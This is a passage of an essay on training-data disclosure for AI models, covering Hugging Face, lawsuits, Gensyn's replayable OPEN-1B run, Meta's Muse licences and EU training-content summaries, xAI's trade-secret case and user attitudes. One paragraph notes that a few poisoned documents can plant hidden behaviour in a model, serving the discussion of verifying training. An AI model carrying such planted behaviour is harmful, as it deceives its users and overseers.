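### Hugging Face as a host

Hugging Face holds its own models to a much higher standard of disclosure than the ones it hosts. Its site has almost 2 million models and about 500,000 datasets, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). The hosted models include Alibaba's Qwen and many others whose makers have not released their training data. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to document their data but does not require them to disclose it.

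If Hugging Face required developers to publish their training data, it would probably lose many of the models people most want. Because 1% of the models account for 99% of downloads, driving away a few large developers would affect most users. Those users could get the same weights elsewhere, and the rule might not persuade anyone to publish data. The drawback of having no such rule is that the site hosts models with secret training data alongside SmolLM3, and a casual visitor may call both open.

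Hugging Face publicly favours disclosure. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf co-wrote *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which grew out of a meeting that Mozilla and EleutherAI held in June 2024. Wolf and his co-authors argue that withholding information about datasets harms transparency, accountability and innovation. Hugging Face's guide to the EU AI Act for open-source developers explains that an open licence exempts makers of general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not from the public summary that Article 53 requires.

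### Whether lawsuits reduced disclosure

EleutherAI's post on the Common Pile says that lawsuits over training data "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have "drastically decreased" companies' transparency. A news report, *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*, attributes the words to Biderman. If she is right, the lawsuits have left copyright holders worse off, because companies still use their work and it is now harder for them to find out.

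The post cites as evidence that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to describe their data mixtures in some detail but largely stopped in 2023. Researchers at some companies also told EleutherAI that they could not release their work on data because of lawsuits.

The lawsuits suggest why a company's lawyers might prefer not to disclose training data. Law360's *AI models link to nonprofit data raises fair use question* reported that several, including *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, refer to Common Crawl, which OpenAI had listed among GPT-3's sources in 2020. Authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 alleged that it had trained its Claude models on the Pile, including Books3. In both cases, plaintiffs could search a published dataset for their own work. The Open Source Initiative had this risk in mind when it argued against requiring developers to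 release datasets.

The lawsuits are probably not the only reason for the secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released with the model in March 2023, withheld the dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. The first novelists sued OpenAI that June. By then ChatGPT had made language models a valuable business, which would have encouraged secrecy even without lawsuits. A company that fears both lawsuits and competitors doesn't need to decide which is its reason for secrecy, so outsiders can't easily separate the two.

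The other half of the claim, that companies still get their data in much the same way, is less certain. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude* reports that AI companies have signed licensing deals with publishers including Axel Springer, News Corporation and the Associated Press. Many websites also began blocking AI companies' crawlers in mid-2023. These changes may matter little next to the trillions of tokens that developers take from the open web, but checking this would require information that companies have stopped publishing.

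EleutherAI names Ai2, Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as organisations that kept releasing data even as lawsuits discouraged others. This shows that publication is possible, but these organisations are also less tempting to sue than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Checking that the published data produced the model

Publishing weights, data and code does not prove that the data and code produced the weights. A developer could train on an extra dataset and leave it out of the release. Repeating the training would usually give different results even if the developer had disclosed everything, so a mismatch would not show that data was left out.

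Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences build up over billions of operations. Two training runs with the same data and methods therefore end with different weights, and an outsider can't tell whether a difference comes from rounding or from a few undisclosed documents in the training data.

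Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, tried to remove that excuse. They work at Gensyn, and they trained a model with 1.6 billion weights in such a way that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same result. Their method has four parts:

1. Every chip adds numbers in one fixed order and follows the same rounding rules, even where this is slower.
2. The random seed and the list of data files determine the order of the documents, so it doesn't depend on how many machines take part.
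3. The 48 chips used in training combine their results in a fixed order, which a single machine can imitate by doing each chip's share in turn.
4. At each step, Gensyn publishes a hash of the model's state. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the original changes.

Gensyn also released the full dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer, such as an Apple laptop, and compare the resulting hash with the published one. If they match, the published data and code produced that step. One machine can't replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered all 80,957.

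The number of steps auditors check matters because a dishonest developer might need to tamper with only a few. If one step were false, auditors who replayed 100 random steps would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. The scheme therefore gives strong assurance only once people have checked nearly every step.

Training ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software on the same chips, so the team could train on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests where the Ai2 model scored 31.9. Much of that gap probably comes from the shorter training. The team also used low-precision arithmetic to save time, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

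Even a perfect audit would not remove the need for trust, because it can show that Gensyn used the published data but not that the data is harmless. A few poisoned documents among hundreds of millions can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and people reading the data may never find them. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, conclude that users of today's leading transparent models still have to trust the developer to a significant degree, because nobody can yet verify training efficiently at that scale. They also warn that openness can help attackers as well as defenders.

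Donaghy and colleagues describe the software library that makes the exact replay possible as proprietary, so the most fully documented training run to date still depends on a component that one company controls.

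## What Meta withholds, and whether withholding it is trade secrecy

Meta named the training datasets for only the first of its Llama models. In the February 2023 paper on that model, Meta's researchers listed seven sources and gave the share of each. Common Crawl supplied 67% of the data, and C4, a cleaned extract from the same archive, another 15%. The rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and books, including Books3, the pirated collection in the Pile. The list was detailed enough that within two months a group led by the company Together had built a public imitation of the dataset, called RedPajama.

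Meta's later descriptions were much more general. The Llama 2 paper, published that July, mentioned a mix of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's own products. The Llama 3 paper of July 2024 gave proportions by subject (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages) but no sources. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta said it had also used licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's interactions with its chatbot.

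### Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new family of models called Muse. The first, Muse Spark, was closed, but Mark Zuckerberg promised that the family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face (2026) welcomed it as the work of "the OGs of open source LLMs".

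Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes where to download the model, which chips and software run it, and the extra safety training Meta gave it before release. The announcement does not mention training data. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a description from the model card that covers the model's size, purpose and safety training.

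The weights come under a new Muse Model License, which is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, lists its main conditions:

- Anyone who uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Reports of this threshold differ.
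- Users must accept Meta's rules on acceptable use.
- These terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on its outputs.

The licence allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many people to ignore its other terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A licence like this puts Muse Spark Open in the lowest tier of the G7's vocabulary, "Weights Available AI". Competitors can inspect the weights, but Meta can still profit from them because the large companies most able to pay have to negotiate.

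### What the EU requires Meta to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Makers of models on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should therefore be broad in scope "instead of technically detailed", and the AI Office should take account of trade secrets.

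The template protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about the data competitors would most like to know about. A maker must name the large public datasets it used, the most heavily crawled web domains (for a big company, the top 10% by amount of content) and any AI models on the market that generated synthetic data. It gives the total amount of data only in broad bands. It must disclose whether it has licensed data from rightsholders and whether those licences cover text, images or something else, but nothing more about them. It can describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public. No field covers the proportions of the data mixture or the design of the filters, so a maker can complete the template honestly and keep most of its training recipe secret.

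Makers of open-source models must still provide the summary. Article 53(2) excuses them only from preparing two sets of technical documents, one for the authorities and one for companies that build on the model. This exemption ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that the exemption therefore does not cover frontier models.

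Outsiders can't easily tell whether Muse Spark Open has passed that limit. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 42 billion active weights would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens. For the closed Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens in each of three categories, or at least 30 trillion in total. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a later version of that model with extra safety training, so its total could be above or below 40 trillion. This may not matter, because the Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences require some commercial users to get separate permission.

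### Meta's summary for Muse Spark

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), in the version dated 8 July, covers the closed Muse Spark.

| What the template asks for | What Meta wrote |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens each of text, images and video, and audio |
| Names of large public datasets | None; a general sentence about public data, licensed data and Meta's own services |
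| Whether Meta licensed data from rightsholders | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes, described in general terms; none named |
| Most relevant domains crawled | None; a link to a page about Meta's web crawlers |
| Data from users | Yes, from people's use of the model and from services "like Facebook and Instagram" |
| Models that generated synthetic data | None named; "a collection of generative AI models" |
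| How Meta respects requests not to use content | A link to the same page about crawlers |
| How Meta removes illegal content | Unspecified "proactive measures", with cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings |

Meta doesn't name any dataset, any domain it crawled or any model it used to generate training data. Instead of listing public datasets, it repeats almost word for word the sentence it used to describe Llama 4's training data. A novelist could learn from this document that Meta crawled the web and bought some licences, but not whether the crawl or the licences covered her books.

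The dates are also puzzling, because Meta put Muse Spark on the European market on 8 April 2026 but gives June 2026 as the latest date for its data. The document may cover later releases, such as 1.1 and 1.2, but it identifies the model only as "Muse Spark".

Meta doesn't claim anywhere in the document that the missing names are trade secrets. The template has several spaces for optional comments, and Meta wrote "N/A" in nearly all of them. Trade secrecy would be a difficult defense for the gaps anyway, since the Trade Secrets Directive does not override disclosure laws of this kind, and the AI Office had considered trade secrets when it decided what to ask for.

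### How open and closed models compare

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. When Blankvoort and colleagues first searched in January 2026, they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four from smaller developers and Hugging Face, along with a similar document from Microsoft. *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab's running record of results, now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models whose summaries the lab believes are due but could not find.

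The AI Accountability Lab checks up to 242 items in each summary and scores each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. Its *Methodology* gives each item a weight from 1 to 25 for importance. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a grade for transparency, and scores for accessibility and comprehension produce a grade for usefulness. One researcher scores the document and another checks the result.

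| Model | Are the weights public? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Yes | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Yes | B+ | B+ |
| Firefly (Adobe) | No | C+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Yes | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Yes | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Yes | C | D+ |
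| Muse Spark (Meta) | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Yes | D | F |

Google and Meta each have an open-weight model and a closed model that received the same grade. This is about the closest the list comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that releasing a model's weights does not change how much its maker discloses about the training data. DeepSeek scored below OpenAI, although anyone can download DeepSeek's model. The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects that built their models around data they could describe openly.

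These grades don't determine whether a summary is lawful. The researchers chose the scoring weights by judgment and counted optional fields as compulsory. They also assumed that a statement was correct unless the document contradicted it, so a well-written false summary could score highly. Still, the lab treats low scores as a sign of a possible breach, and it cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether makers have complied. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

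Muse Spark Open is not on any of the lab's lists, including the list of missing summaries. The lab may have missed an existing summary, since finding summaries has been its main difficulty. Meta may also intend the Muse Spark summary to cover both models, though it has not added Muse Spark Open to the names in the July version.

### Three reasons for withholding data

In October 2024, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was being cautious about sharing details of its training data while rules such as California's transparency law were still developing. The Verge reported that Meta also cited safety. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance, but he seems to have been explaining why the more advanced Muse Wonder is closed. None of these reasons concerns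 the competitive value of the data.

Competitive value is still a plausible motive for withholding this information. RedPajama showed how quickly others could use a list of sources and proportions, and Meta's current models compete with strong open-weight models from China. Trade secret law protects this kind of value, which here lies mainly in the data mixture and the filters.

Legal exposure is a different motive, and the best evidence for it comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*. In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training Llama on their books. They had traced the books through Meta's paper on Llama, which named Books3 as a source. The Llama 2 paper came out eleven days after the suit without a list of sources, but that was probably too soon for the suit to have caused the omission.

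In January 2025 the court released internal documents showing that Meta employees had downloaded books from LibGen, a much larger pirate library. One memo advised that Meta should never publicly disclose that it had trained on LibGen and warned that press coverage could weaken its position with regulators. Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's request to keep passages in such documents sealed, writing that the request was meant to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business information that competitors could use.

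Chhabria ruled on only a few documents, not Llama's whole training recipe, and refusing to seal them did not decide whether they were trade secrets. But he had seen what Meta wanted to hide, and he concluded that Meta was not hiding it for competitive reasons. In June 2025 he ruled for Meta on the main claim, holding that training on the books was fair use on the evidence before him because the authors had shown too little harm to the market for their work. The decision bound only the thirteen authors then in the case, and it left open whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books while downloading them. A company in Meta's position could reasonably conclude that the next group of authors might bring better evidence, and that a list of training sources would help them find it.

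Privacy and contracts are a third reason for withholding data. Meta can't publish people's prompts to its chatbot, and a publisher that licenses its archive may insist on confidentiality. This explains why Meta might not publish certain texts or name certain partners, but not why it left out the public datasets and web domains.

The three reasons overlap in practice, because a firm that doesn't disclose its training data can keep a good data mixture from competitors, a pirated source from authors and a private archive from everyone. It can do all this without having to show that its data meets the legal test for a trade secret.

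### When a maker of open-weight models claims trade secrecy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the argument in court that Meta has not made in its summary. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued three days before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets without compensation and would violate its freedom of speech. By then xAI had already released the weights of two models, Grok-1 and Grok 2.5.

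xAI argued that even the sources and sizes of its datasets were valuable, because a competitor such as OpenAI would acquire an important dataset it lacked if it learned that xAI was using it. This reasonably explains how a list of sources could have commercial value, and it comes from a firm that gives away some of its weights. The charge that open-weight developers still rely on trade secrecy accurately describes the legal position of at least xAI.

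In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's case went ahead. He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown that its own were. A firm that wants this protection has to explain, at least to a judge, what is special about its data, and few firms have had to do so.

xAI has also published summaries for the EU. AI Accountability Lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness, slightly better than Meta's. This weakens the claim that any summary of sources would expose valuable secrets, though only a little, since a C summary leaves out a lot.

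### What the weights reveal anyway

A developer that releases weights cannot control everything outsiders learn from them. Cooper and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, also tested the first Llama model. Its 65-billion-weight version had memorised only about 4% of the book well enough to reproduce a passage at least half the time, compared with 42% for Llama 3.1 70B. Meta had named a source of pirated books for the earlier model and no source of books for the later one, yet the book was much easier to detect in the later model.

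Anyone with the weights can repeat this test, so Meta could hardly claim that its use of *Harry Potter* is still a secret. But the test reveals nothing about how Meta chose, filtered or weighted its sources. Those choices are the most likely to qualify as trade secrets, and releasing the weights leaves them largely hidden.

### The defence that users need only the weights

Many people who use open-weight models say the missing data doesn't matter to them. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts made between March 2023 and January 2025 and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed.

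The members they call pragmatists cared about what they could do with a model. They wanted to keep private data at home, avoid sudden changes to a company's service and experiment cheaply. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Another called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain one. Members noted that commercial limits in licences rarely affect individuals, which is probably true of the revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open.

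Other members disagreed. Some thought a model is open source only if its maker releases the data and code needed to rebuild it. Others thought the code that runs the model was enough, since software has never needed open icons or other assets to count as open source. The study does not show how common each view is, even on the forum. Because the forum began with Llama, it is likely to attract people who are happy with what Meta releases.

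The pragmatists are right that weights are useful without data, and most of them would gain little from a list of crawled domains. But those who need the list are mostly people who don't use the model, such as authors looking for their books and researchers checking whether test questions were in the training data. Publishing the list would not make the weights less useful to those who want only the weights, so their satisfaction is not a reason for Meta to withhold it.
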